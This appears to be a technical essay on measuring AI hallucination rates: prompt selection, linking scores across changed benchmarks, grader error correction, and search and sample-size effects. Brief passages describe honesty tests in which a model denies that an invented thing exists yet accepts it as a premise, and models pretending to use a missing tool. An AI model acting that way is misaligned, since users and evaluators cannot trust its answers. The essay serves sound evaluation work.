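The main reason to use hard prompts is that a test needs fewer of them to detect an improvement. Suppose a new model halves the error rate on every kind of prompt, from 2% to 1% on ordinary prompts and from 40% to 20% on hard ones. If the developer gives each model its own random sample, a standard formula shows that it needs about 2,300 ordinary prompts per model, but only about 80 hard ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. When a person or an expensive grading model has to check every claim in a long answer, this difference can determine whether the developer can afford the test.

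A developer can choose hard prompts by subject, by how obscure the facts are, or by how much harm a mistake would do, without looking at any model's answers. OpenAI defines its factuality-heavy set by the content of the conversations, so that set should be less exposed than the flagged one to the bias that comes from selecting an earlier model's failures. It may still have some of that bias, because OpenAI also describes all three sets as showing scenarios in which the model is most likely to hallucinate. OpenAI also calls the high-stakes prompts "difficult" without specifying for which model.

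If the reported gains came mainly from choosing prompts that earlier models had failed on, they should be largest on the flagged set, but in the published figures they never are. GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both improved more on high-stakes prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna each improved about as much on the factuality-heavy set as on the flagged set. This is evidence against a large bias, but not proof, because flagged conversations may also contain questions that are hard for every model, which would reduce the gain and could hide the bias.

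The evidence of improvement is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its gain of about 60% also appears on prompts that OpenAI did not choose based on user complaints. Astra's reported improvement in factual accuracy comes entirely from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, and the system card gives no comparison with other prompts.

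## Linking scores when the test itself changes

When Artificial Analysis replaced the AA-Omniscience question set in October 2026, most models' scores fell. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to "the dataset change, not model regression". The company had removed saturated questions, which so many models answer correctly that they no longer distinguish between models.

The original set had 6,000 questions, and version 1.1 has 3,000. Artificial Analysis says it filtered out saturated questions, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It gives no count for most of these changes and no rule for deciding when a question is saturated. Since it also added questions, it must have removed at least 3,000 of the originals. If it made no other changes, it removed at least 2,400 of the 5,400 unpublished questions (44%) because they were saturated.

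The company does state its rule for CritPt v2, a set of 70 physics problems. It dropped the 30 problems that seven leading models solved in all five attempts, and its overall ranking uses only the remaining 40.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and declines to answer 10. The evaluator then removes 40 questions, 39 that the model got right and 1 that it got wrong.

| | All 100 questions | The remaining 60 |
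|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 (70%) | 31 (52%) |
| Error share | 20% | 32% |
| Error rate when answering | 22% | 38% |
| Error rate when not correct | 67% | 66% |
| Net score | 50 | 20 |

The error rate when not correct leaves out correct answers, so it hardly moves for models that got nearly all the removed questions right. It can move more for other models. Suppose an older model got 50 of the 100 questions right, got 40 wrong and left 10 unanswered. If the 40 removed questions were 30 it got right and 10 it got wrong, its error rate when not correct would fall from 80% (40 of 50) to 75% (30 of 40).

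An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by running the older model on the new version of the test. Exam boards can't retest last year's students, but Artificial Analysis had version 1.1 results for 86 models at launch. The size of the measured improvement still depends on the test version. In the example, the newer model's error share is 50% lower than the older one's on the full set (20 wrong answers against 40) but only 37% lower on the remaining questions (19 against 30).

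A model that its developer has withdrawn cannot be rerun on the new test, so readers need a way to convert its old score to the new scale. Artificial Analysis also changed its grading model in August 2026, which complicates comparisons with earlier scores, although it reported that most models moved by less than a point on its overall index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### What makes two scores interchangeable

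In 2000, the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five requirements for equating, the strict kind of conversion that makes scores interchangeable.

| Requirement | Meaning | How a test of AI models might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both versions measure the same ability | One tests recall, and the other tests summaries of a document |
| Equal reliability | Both versions measure it equally precisely | One has far fewer questions that separate the models |
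| Symmetry | Converting a score and then converting it back gives the original score | The analyst predicts one score from the other by regression |
| Equity | A test-taker has no reason to prefer either version | A model saw some of one version's questions in training |
| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers it is based on | Claude models give one conversion and Gemini models another |

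Regression fails the symmetry requirement because it pulls predictions towards the average. If two versions of the test have the same spread of scores and a correlation of 0.8, a model 10 points above average on the old version has a predicted score 8 points above average on the new one. Converting that score back gives 6.4 points above average, not 10.

Frederic Lord, who formulated the equity requirement, showed that imperfect tests can meet it exactly only if they are already so alike that they don't need equating. Exam boards therefore try to meet the requirements for equating approximately. When two tests fall well short of them, the scores are only linked, not equated, and small differences between converted scores mean little.

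Population invariance may be the hardest requirement for a factual test to meet. When Jackson and colleagues compared models across AA-Omniscience's six domains, three developers each had the top model in at least one domain. If a new version contained more law questions, it would become harder for some developers' models than for others. An evaluator can check for this by calculating the conversion separately for each developer's models and comparing the results.

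### Converting a score with anchor items

If the same models take both versions, linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the average:

new score = new average + (new SD ÷ old SD) × (old score − old average)

When different models take different versions of a test, average scores alone can't show whether the test got harder or the models got worse. Anchor items, the questions that appear in both versions, can separate the two explanations. Here is an invented example, with all scores in per cent.

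| | Old version | Anchor items | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Average 60, SD 10 | Average 50, SD 10 | – |
| 2026 models | – | Average 60, SD 10 | Average 55, SD 12 |

The overall average fell from 60 to 55, but the 2026 models scored 10 points higher on identical questions, so the new version must be harder.

The analyst uses the anchor items to convert a new score of 61 to the old scale. A 61 is half a standard deviation above the 2026 average, which corresponds to 65 on the anchor items. Among the 2025 models, 65 on the anchor items is one and a half standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 75 on the old version. A 2026 model that scores 61 therefore looks 9 points worse than a 2025 model that scored 70, but is 5 points better on the old scale.

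A straight line fits badly if the new version is much harder at one end of the scale than at the other. Equipercentile equating instead matches scores with the same rank. If 90% of models score below 80 on the old version and 90% of the same models score below 62 on the new one, then 80 converts to 62.

This method needs many test-takers, especially near the top. Among 86 models, the top 5% is only about four. Those four may not be separate models, since the three highest net scores on version 1.1 (67, 65 and 64) all come from Claude Fable 5.2 run at different effort settings.

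### Item response theory

The methods above convert total scores. Item response theory instead estimates the chance that a given model will answer a given question correctly. In the two-parameter version, that chance is

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2.

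*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares this formula with two others. The one-parameter version gives every question the same discrimination. The three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

Removing easy questions need not change a model's estimated ability. In the example at the start of this section, suppose all the questions have a discrimination of 1, the 60 remaining ones have a difficulty of 0, and the 40 removed ones have a difficulty of −3.6. A model with an ability of 0.07 should then get 31 of the 60 right and 39 of the 40. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 52% when the 40 are removed, but its ability stays at 0.07.

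The theory can also be used to calculate how much precision a test loses when questions are removed. A question's information, which measures how much it helps in estimating a model's ability, is *a*²P(1 − P). It is highest when the model has a 50% chance of success. The 40 removed questions provided about 6% of the test's information for the model in the example, but 47% for a weaker model with an ability of −2. A test that drops saturated questions can therefore remain precise for new models while becoming much less precise for old ones, which violates the requirement of equal reliability.

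### How anchors fix the scale

Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the zero point of each separate analysis is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too. A score of 1.0 from a 2025 analysis may therefore not represent the same ability as a score of 1.0 from a 2026 analysis. Anchor items are used to convert scores from one scale to the other.

| Anchor item | Difficulty in the 2025 analysis | Difficulty in the 2026 analysis |
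|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The mean-sigma method chooses the line that gives both sets of difficulties the same average and spread. The 2026 difficulties are 1.2 times as spread out, and their average is −0.5 instead of 0, so

2025 scale = 2026 scale ÷ 1.2 + 0.42

A new model with an ability of 1.0 in the 2026 analysis has an ability of 1.25 on the 2025 scale.

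With this method, one badly estimated difficulty can shift the whole line. Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord published an alternative in 1983 that finds the line that brings the two analyses' predicted total scores on the anchor items as close as possible at every level of ability. It accounts for discrimination and is less sensitive to a single extreme difficulty. Analysts who have all the question-level results can avoid the conversion by fitting both versions in one analysis.

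### Separate scales for knowing and answering

Standard item response models require every answer to be scored as right or wrong. If an analyst counts abstentions as wrong, an AI model that becomes more cautious appears to lose ability. If the analyst leaves them out, each AI model's score reflects only the questions it answered.

The nominal response model, which R. Darrell Bock published in 1972, can handle three outcomes. It gives each outcome *k* (right, wrong or abstained) its own slope and intercept:

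P(*k*) = exp(*a*ₖθ + *c*ₖ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all three outcomes

The analyst does not have to assume that an abstention lies halfway between a wrong answer and a right one. But the formula still has only one ability parameter, θ, so it can't represent two models that know the same amount and differ only in caution.

Other statistical models, designed for students who skip questions, measure ability and the tendency to answer on separate scales. The two small OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA show why this separation matters. The last column of the table is in log-odds, the unit of the ability scale. If all the questions had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the difference in log-odds would equal the difference in ability.

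| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, counting abstentions as wrong | 16.0% | 20.6% | −0.3 |
| Right when told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% | +0.1 |
| Answered without that instruction | 36.8% | 97.4% | −4.2 |

The newer GPT-5-mini appears less able than o4-mini when both are placed on a single right-or-wrong scale. With separate scales for knowledge and tendency to answer, it scores slightly higher on knowledge and far lower on tendency to answer.

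Two-scale models usually assume that, for a given level of knowledge and willingness to answer, whether a test-taker answers a question is unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. An AI model that tends to decline the questions it would get wrong violates this assumption. The evaluator should therefore estimate knowledge from a run in which the AI model must answer every question, and willingness to answer from a run in which it may decline. Declining the right questions is a third ability, which the evaluator can measure by comparing the two runs question by question.

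### The 1986 reading anomaly

Identical questions don't guarantee a fair link if the conditions around them change. The best-known example comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what American schoolchildren know. Its 1986 results showed a steep fall in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, though reading ability rarely changes that much in two years.

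Many of the reading questions were the same in both years, but the assessment's designers had rearranged the test booklets, changing the order of the questions, the subjects that appeared alongside them and the time limits. The statistical link treated the repeated questions as equally difficult in both years, so any effect of the new booklets showed up as a change in the pupils' reading ability.

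In 1988, the assessment gave the 1984 and 1986 booklets to randomly equivalent groups of pupils. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who led the investigation, concluded that the changes in procedure explained much of the apparent decline. They advised keeping the measure the same when trying to measure change.

The same could happen with an AI benchmark if an evaluator keeps all the anchor questions but adds a line to the prompt encouraging models to admit ignorance. Older models took the test without that line, so if it leads the new models to decline more of the anchor questions, linking the scores will count the effect of the prompt as a change in the models. The evaluator can detect this by running one unchanged model with both prompts.

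### When anchor questions drift

Anchor questions can also change in difficulty while their wording and the test conditions stay the same. Exam boards keep their anchor questions secret and use them with thousands of students. AI evaluators have a harder task, partly because questions leak into training data. Suppose 20 of 100 anchor questions have leaked. Without the leak, a new model would get 50 of the 100 right, including 10 of those 20. If it gets all 20 right because of the leak, its anchor score rises to 60 even though its general knowledge hasn't improved. The link would then make the new version of the test look harder than it is and raise every score converted from it.

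Facts also go out of date. If the reference answer names a minister who has since left office, a model trained on newer data may give the new minister's name and be marked wrong. Precise questions reduce this problem, and those in AA-Omniscience include details such as software version numbers. Very recent facts put older models at a disadvantage, because they could not have learned them. Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the original questions became answerable only in 2025, so this should have had little effect on the original test.

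The models taking the test are few and closely related. Models from one developer often share training data and may therefore make the same mistakes. If most of the models in an analysis come from a few families, the estimated question difficulties partly reflect which questions those families happen to answer correctly.

Psychometricians call a question biased in this way an instance of differential item functioning: it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. To test anchor questions for it between two generations of models, an analyst would:

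1. Estimate each question's difficulty separately for the old and the new models.
2. Put both sets of estimates on one scale, using the questions least likely to have drifted.
3. Subtract the old difficulty of each remaining question from the new one.
4. Divide the difference by its standard error, and flag the question if the result is too large to be due to chance.

Suppose a question's estimated difficulty falls from 0.5 to −0.7, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. The difference is −1.2, and dividing it by its standard error of 0.42 gives about −2.8. A shift that large would occur by chance about once in 200 tests. An analyst who tests hundreds of questions should therefore expect a few such results even if nothing has drifted, and needs a stricter threshold.

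Dhar and colleagues used this procedure to compare languages instead of model generations. They gave 102 models mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 models a general knowledge test in seven languages. As anchors, they chose the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rankings varied least between languages. They then compared each remaining question in translation with its English original, and limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%.

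| | Mathematics problems | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a significant shift, average across languages | 48% | 32% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both tests, the average shift was equivalent to changing the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points, or about 38 points for the flagged questions. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. Moving to a new generation of models is also a different kind of change from translating a test. But the study shows that questions with the same meaning can be poor anchors, even after adjusting for one language being harder overall.

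The study also found that discrimination was much less stable than difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the languages' rankings of the mathematics problems was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. When there are few models and the anchors are unreliable, the one-parameter formula may therefore give a safer link than the more detailed ones.

The procedure is partly circular because it needs some trustworthy anchors to find the untrustworthy ones. If three-quarters of the questions had leaked, the analysis would treat the leak as a gain in ability and flag the clean questions as harder than before.

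Keeping some questions secret helps to solve this. At the launch of version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on its published and secret questions. The correlation was 0.991, and scores on the published questions were 0.2 points lower on average. This is a useful baseline because the published questions were new. If later models do noticeably better on the published questions than on the secret ones, leakage is a likely cause.

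### One scale for many benchmarks

Researchers have used a similar approach to compare models that took entirely different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Their formula is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

It has the same form as the two-parameter formula, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because models scored on several benchmarks serve as anchor items.

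The scale was fixed by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4o's capability was 1.77 and that of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 85% and 93%.

On average, the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The capability estimates also explained 85% of the variation in an outside measure, the length of task that models could complete.

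One number can't describe every strength, however. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. Another analysis of essentially the same data found a second dimension, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness". A conversion based on Claude models would therefore differ from one based on Gemini models.

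The index also uses each benchmark's average score instead of its individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any data. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested models in different ways. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

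The uncertainty in a score can be larger than the gap between two generations. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 126.2 (range 120.8 to 130.1) and GPT-4o at 128.8 (range 124.2 to 130.7).

Anthropic built its own version of the index for the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models and tests connect the internal data with the public data, so the company warns against comparing its scores with Epoch AI's. It says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make the new model look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to give a precise measurement of the model.

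*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits a similar formula to Artificial Analysis' results for 733 model versions and uses knowledge tests to estimate a separate scale. It assumes that a version's capability never changes, so it treats an updated model as a new version even if the developer keeps the same name.

None of these scales isolates fabrication, and nobody appears to have published one that does. A general capability score is a poor substitute. In Jackson and colleagues' first AA-Omniscience results, Llama 3.1 405B had one of the better net scores despite trailing newer models on general tests, while MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did poorly despite doing well on general tests.

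A fabrication scale would need counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions for many models on several overlapping tests. Anthropic has some of this data from running several Claude models without web search on AA-Omniscience, SimpleQA Verified and its own 100Q-Hard, and grading each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. An analyst could use the question-level results to fit separate scales for a model's factual knowledge and its tendency to answer rather than abstain. But a scale based only on Claude models might not apply to other developers' models. A fabrication scale should also exclude tests of whether a summary matches its source, since a model can summarize a document accurately without being able to tell whether it is true.

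### Benchmarks that broke their own series

Vectara, a company that makes AI search tools, runs a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported statements when they summarize a document. In late 2025, it replaced the mostly short articles in the test with a larger set that included much longer and more technical documents. Several leading models had error rates above 10% on the new set, whereas rates of a few per cent had been common on the old one. If a reader joined the two series, the change of documents would look like a sudden rise in fabrication.

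Anthropic changed two of its honesty tests for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. In the false-premises test, a model is asked directly whether something invented, such as a fictional theory, exists. It is also asked how people use the invented thing, as if it were real. Anthropic calls the model dishonest if it denies that the thing exists when asked directly but accepts the false premise in the other question. Anthropic made this test substantially harder because the version in the Claude Opus 4.6 card had become saturated.

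A harder version of the test could produce a lower dishonesty rate. If the inventions are more convincing, a model may accept them even when asked directly. It would then be consistently wrong, which does not count as dishonest. The old rates may therefore need adjusting downwards rather than upwards.

Anthropic's multilingual test used questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked each question only in the article's language. For Claude Mythos Preview, it also used translations into the other 11 languages, which are harder because a model has to apply what it learned in one language to a question in another.

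Anthropic's comparison of input hallucinations, such as pretending to use a missing tool, has a selection bias. The company chose prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate and acknowledges that this raised that model's hallucination rate.

Developers could prevent most of these breaks by running the old and new versions side by side for at least one release, as the reading assessment did in 1988. They could also publish each model's results on the questions that appear in both versions. Artificial Analysis could do this for AA-Omniscience without revealing any questions, because it tested many models on both.

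Error accumulates when a score passes through several links, even if each link is good. If each link has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, a score that has passed through four links has a standard error of 4 points from the linking alone. Rerunning an old model on the current test avoids this build-up, so developers should keep old models available to evaluators for as long as they claim progress over them.

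## Grading errors, test settings and statistical uncertainty

OpenAI has published two sets of error rates for the same model, both with web search on. In August 2025, it reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false. In December, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the model, by then renamed GPT-5 Thinking, with two successors. Marina Lyubimova's report on the website AIgazine gave GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level error rate as 1.1%. But the share of the model's responses with a major error had risen since August.

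| GPT-5 Thinking, with web search | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% |

OpenAI described the two tests in almost the same words. Both used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and a grading model with web access. In December, OpenAI also divided the results into five domains, including law and news, but these were subsets of the prompts, so they can't explain a change in the total. The conversations may have come from different months, and OpenAI may have changed the grader. The model may also have changed, because OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest version of each earlier model.

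In August, the model made about one false claim for every three responses, but only one response in 21 had a major error, so most errors must have been minor or clustered in the same responses. In December, 1.1% of claims were false and 7.3% of responses had major errors. Both rates can be right only if responses averaged at least 6.6 claims, and at exactly 6.6, every false claim would have to be a major error in a separate response. The December responses therefore probably contained more claims than August's average of 7.5, or the grader split them into smaller claims or overlooked more minor errors.

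Comparing rates across the two cards gives implausible results. In the December card, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false and 5.8% of its responses were flawed. Compared with GPT-5 Thinking's August figures, the rate of false claims fell by 82% while the rate of flawed responses rose by 21%. Within the December card, the two rates fell by 27% and 21%, respectively.

OpenAI's warning that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" concerns tests of disallowed content. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 on hateful prompts in the May 2026 card and 1.000 in the August card.

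### How a grader's mistakes distort the rate

A grader can pass a false claim or flag a true one. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims it passes. Together they determine the measured error rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a grader has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and a new model makes half as many false claims as the old one.

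| Per 10,000 claims | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 50 |
| False claims the grader flags | 80 | 40 |
| True claims the grader flags | 198 | 199 |
| Measured error rate | 2.78% | 2.39% |

The true error rate falls by 50%, but the measured rate falls by only 14%, because most of the claims the grader flags are true. At a true error rate of 1%, this grader would need a specificity above 99.2% for most of the claims it flags to be real errors.

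Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old model, the corrected rate is (2.78% − 2%) ÷ 78%, or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using this correction and reporting a confidence interval when language models grade other models. An evaluator first has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of claims whose correct labels are known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses the uncertainty of the corrected rate under the assumption that the calibration set is independent of the test data.

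The correction can make a comparison worse if the grader detects one model's errors more reliably than the other's. Suppose two models both have a true error rate of 5%, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of each model's correct claims. It catches 80% of the old model's errors but only 50% of the new model's, which are subtler.

| | Old model | New model | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 5% | |
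| Measured error rate | 4.95% | 3.45% | 30% |
| Corrected with the old model's sensitivity | 5% | 3.1% | 38% |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 5% | 5% | 0% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration between models. The correction for grading errors divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags claims at random. With a weak grader, the divisor is small and magnifies any error introduced by sharing the calibration. Evaluators should therefore calibrate the grader separately for each model.

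### How accurate are the graders?

To validate the grader for GPT-5, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

This supports using the grader, but an agreement rate doesn't measure the grader's sensitivity or specificity. If 1% of claims are false, a grader that passes everything is right 99% of the time but catches no false claims. The 75% agreement rate also probably doesn't come from a random sample of claims. If the people and the grader had each flagged a tenth of the claims, they would have agreed on at least 80%. The sample may have contained an unusually large share of disputed claims.

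*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives more useful figures, though for a different task. The researchers used an AI judge to find similar pairs of items from different peer reviews. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. A fact-checker with the same accuracy would wrongly flag about 3.2% of the claims of a model that never made a mistake. When the judge marked less than about 3.2% of pairs as similar, the correction for its errors gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero.

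A calibration set of this size is too small to measure rare errors. Three mistakes in 94 are consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 2% to within 0.2 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 19,000 claims known to be true.

Evaluators sometimes hand-check only the responses that the grader marked as failures. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.2 on an image test about self-harm and found that some of the failures were false alarms. Such a check can't find errors that the grader missed. If a developer removes false alarms from the new model's results but not the old model's, the comparison will overstate the new model's improvement.

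### Wrong and outdated answer keys

On short-answer tests, a grader can correctly compare a response with the reference answer and still give the wrong mark because the reference answer is false. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are false, and a model loses the mark on all of those questions, even when its answer is true. If its true error rate fell from 4% to 2%, its measured error rate would fall from 6.9% to 4.9%, a relative reduction of 28% instead of 50%. False reference answers therefore matter most when models are close to a perfect score.

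Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified partly because some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong. They filtered and modified the questions and improved the instructions for the grading model. A model's scores on the two versions can therefore differ because of the selection of questions, the corrected answers or the grading instructions. To isolate the effect of the corrected answers, an evaluator would have to grade the same stored responses against both answer keys.

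Some test designers try to keep answers from going out of date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of stored knowledge that uses only questions about facts that don't change or facts tied to a specified date, such as who was US president in 1995. Wikipedia must support every answer, so the models probably saw each fact in training.

### Tests with and without web search

Web search can change a model's error rate more than moving to a newer model does. Two charts in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card show the share of false claims in biographies written for the FActScore prompts, one with browsing enabled and one with it disabled.

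| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

o3 is clearly more accurate than o4-mini without search but slightly less accurate with it. gpt-5-thinking is more accurate than o3 in both settings, and on these prompts it was more accurate without search than o3 was with search.

Whether a later upgrade improved the model at all depends on whether search is enabled. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* (2026), a collection of published statistics, lists the December card's rates measured without search. The table combines these rates with Lyubimova's figures.

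| Responses with a major error | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 5.8% | 10.9% |

With search, the share of responses with major errors was 21% higher for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-5, but without search it was 24% lower, so OpenAI could have announced either an increase or a decrease. The size of an improvement also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. With search, GPT-5.2's share was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's.

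The smaller gpt-5-main shows a similar contrast. Its claims were false 26% less often than GPT-4o's in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with search, but more often in biographies written without search (6.9% against 5.6%). The prompts also differed between the two tests, so search may not be the only reason for the contrast.

A test of what users encounter should include search only where users have it. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT searches by default but that many requests through its API, the interface for software developers, don't use search, so the two groups need separate results. To test whether a model recognises what it doesn't know, an evaluator could leave search on and record whether the model looks up the facts it would otherwise get wrong.

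Search also makes tests harder to control. Both models should be tested over the same period, because a model that searches a year later may find better sources or the test's answers. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on biology questions with search on, it blocked results from a list of websites. A grader that searches the web may also find the same mistaken page as the model and accept the false claim. If the new model relies on search more than the old one, the grader may miss more of the new model's errors.

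### Reasoning effort, formatting and test software

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. OpenAI ran each model at its maximum reasoning effort, which was "high" for GPT-5.1 and "xhigh", a new setting above "high", for GPT-5.2. The comparison shows how each model performed at its highest setting, but some of the gain may come from extra computation that GPT-5.1 didn't have.

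The GPT-5.2 launch announcement and system card, published on the same day, both list GPT-5.1 as making errors in 8.8% of responses with search and 12.7% without. For GPT-5.2, the announcement gives 6.1% and 12.0%, while the reported figures from the card are 5.8% and 10.9%. The relative reduction in the error rate without search is therefore 6% or 14%, depending on the document. A different effort setting or a different version of GPT-5.2 could explain the discrepancy.

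More reasoning doesn't always reduce errors. In the summarization results that EliteContentMarketer lists from Vectara's leaderboard, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had an error rate of 11.3%, compared with 6.1% for DeepSeek V3. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning effort. An evaluator would need to run one model at several effort settings, and compare old and new models both at equal effort and at their default settings.

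Formatting instructions can also have a large effect. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model receives a question about a scientific chart without the image. When the instructions required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time. With looser instructions, it did so 54% of the time. GPT-5.1's rate was about 34% in both cases. GPT-5.2 did worse in both versions of the test, but the measured decline was much larger with the strict format.

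The software that runs a test can also affect the scores. In the December card, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 48.2 on HealthBench and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 47.6. After OpenAI updated its implementation of the test and recalculated the scores for its May 2026 card, GPT-5.2 Instant scored higher, at 51.5 to 50.8. Differences of less than a point are too small to support a ranking that would hold after such changes.

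### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an upgrade has reduced the share of responses with an error from 2% to 1.5%. If each model gets its own random sample, a standard formula gives the number of prompts each needs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.02 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

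An imperfect grader increases the number of prompts needed. If the grader had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% for whole responses, the measured rates would be 3.56% and 3.17%. The difference between them is smaller than the true difference, and false alarms add noise, so each model would need about 33,500 prompts.

Giving both models the same prompts can make the test much cheaper. Suppose 1.2% of prompts defeat both models, 0.8% defeat only the old one, and 0.3% defeat only the new one. With a perfect grader, the developer would need only about 3,450 prompts:

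(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.008 + 0.003) ÷ (0.008 − 0.003)² ≈ 3,450

A paired test needs fewer prompts because prompts that both models get wrong no longer add noise. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the test would still need about 10,800 prompts.

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results, ignores every prompt on which both models succeed or both fail. If the models are equally reliable, each remaining prompt is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose only the old model fails on 15 prompts and only the new one fails on 5. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For a split of 14 to 6, the figure is about 12%, so one prompt can decide whether the result counts as significant.

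OpenAI used an exact version of this test in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, but for disallowed content. The new model's 5.1-point drop on sexual content was statistically significant, but its larger 7.7-point drop on hateful content was not, so the size of a change alone doesn't show whether it could be due to chance. OpenAI also called the model's factual improvements "significant", but named no test for them.

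### Clustered claims, repeated answers and many comparisons

Because errors can cluster, the claims in a long answer don't count as separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (claims per response − 1) × correlation within a response

If 1,000 responses contain 8 claims each and the correlation between claims in the same response is 0.2, the design effect is 2.4. The 8,000 claims carry about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. An analyst who ignores this will calculate a standard error that is about a third too small.

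Another solution is to resample whole responses. The researchers who studied peer reviews did the equivalent by drawing 82 papers at random from their set of 82, allowing repeats, and keeping all the pairs from each. They also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small calibration set, then calculated the corrected rate. The spread of the results over 10,000 repetitions gave a confidence interval that included both sources of uncertainty. They still assumed that the judge was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs.

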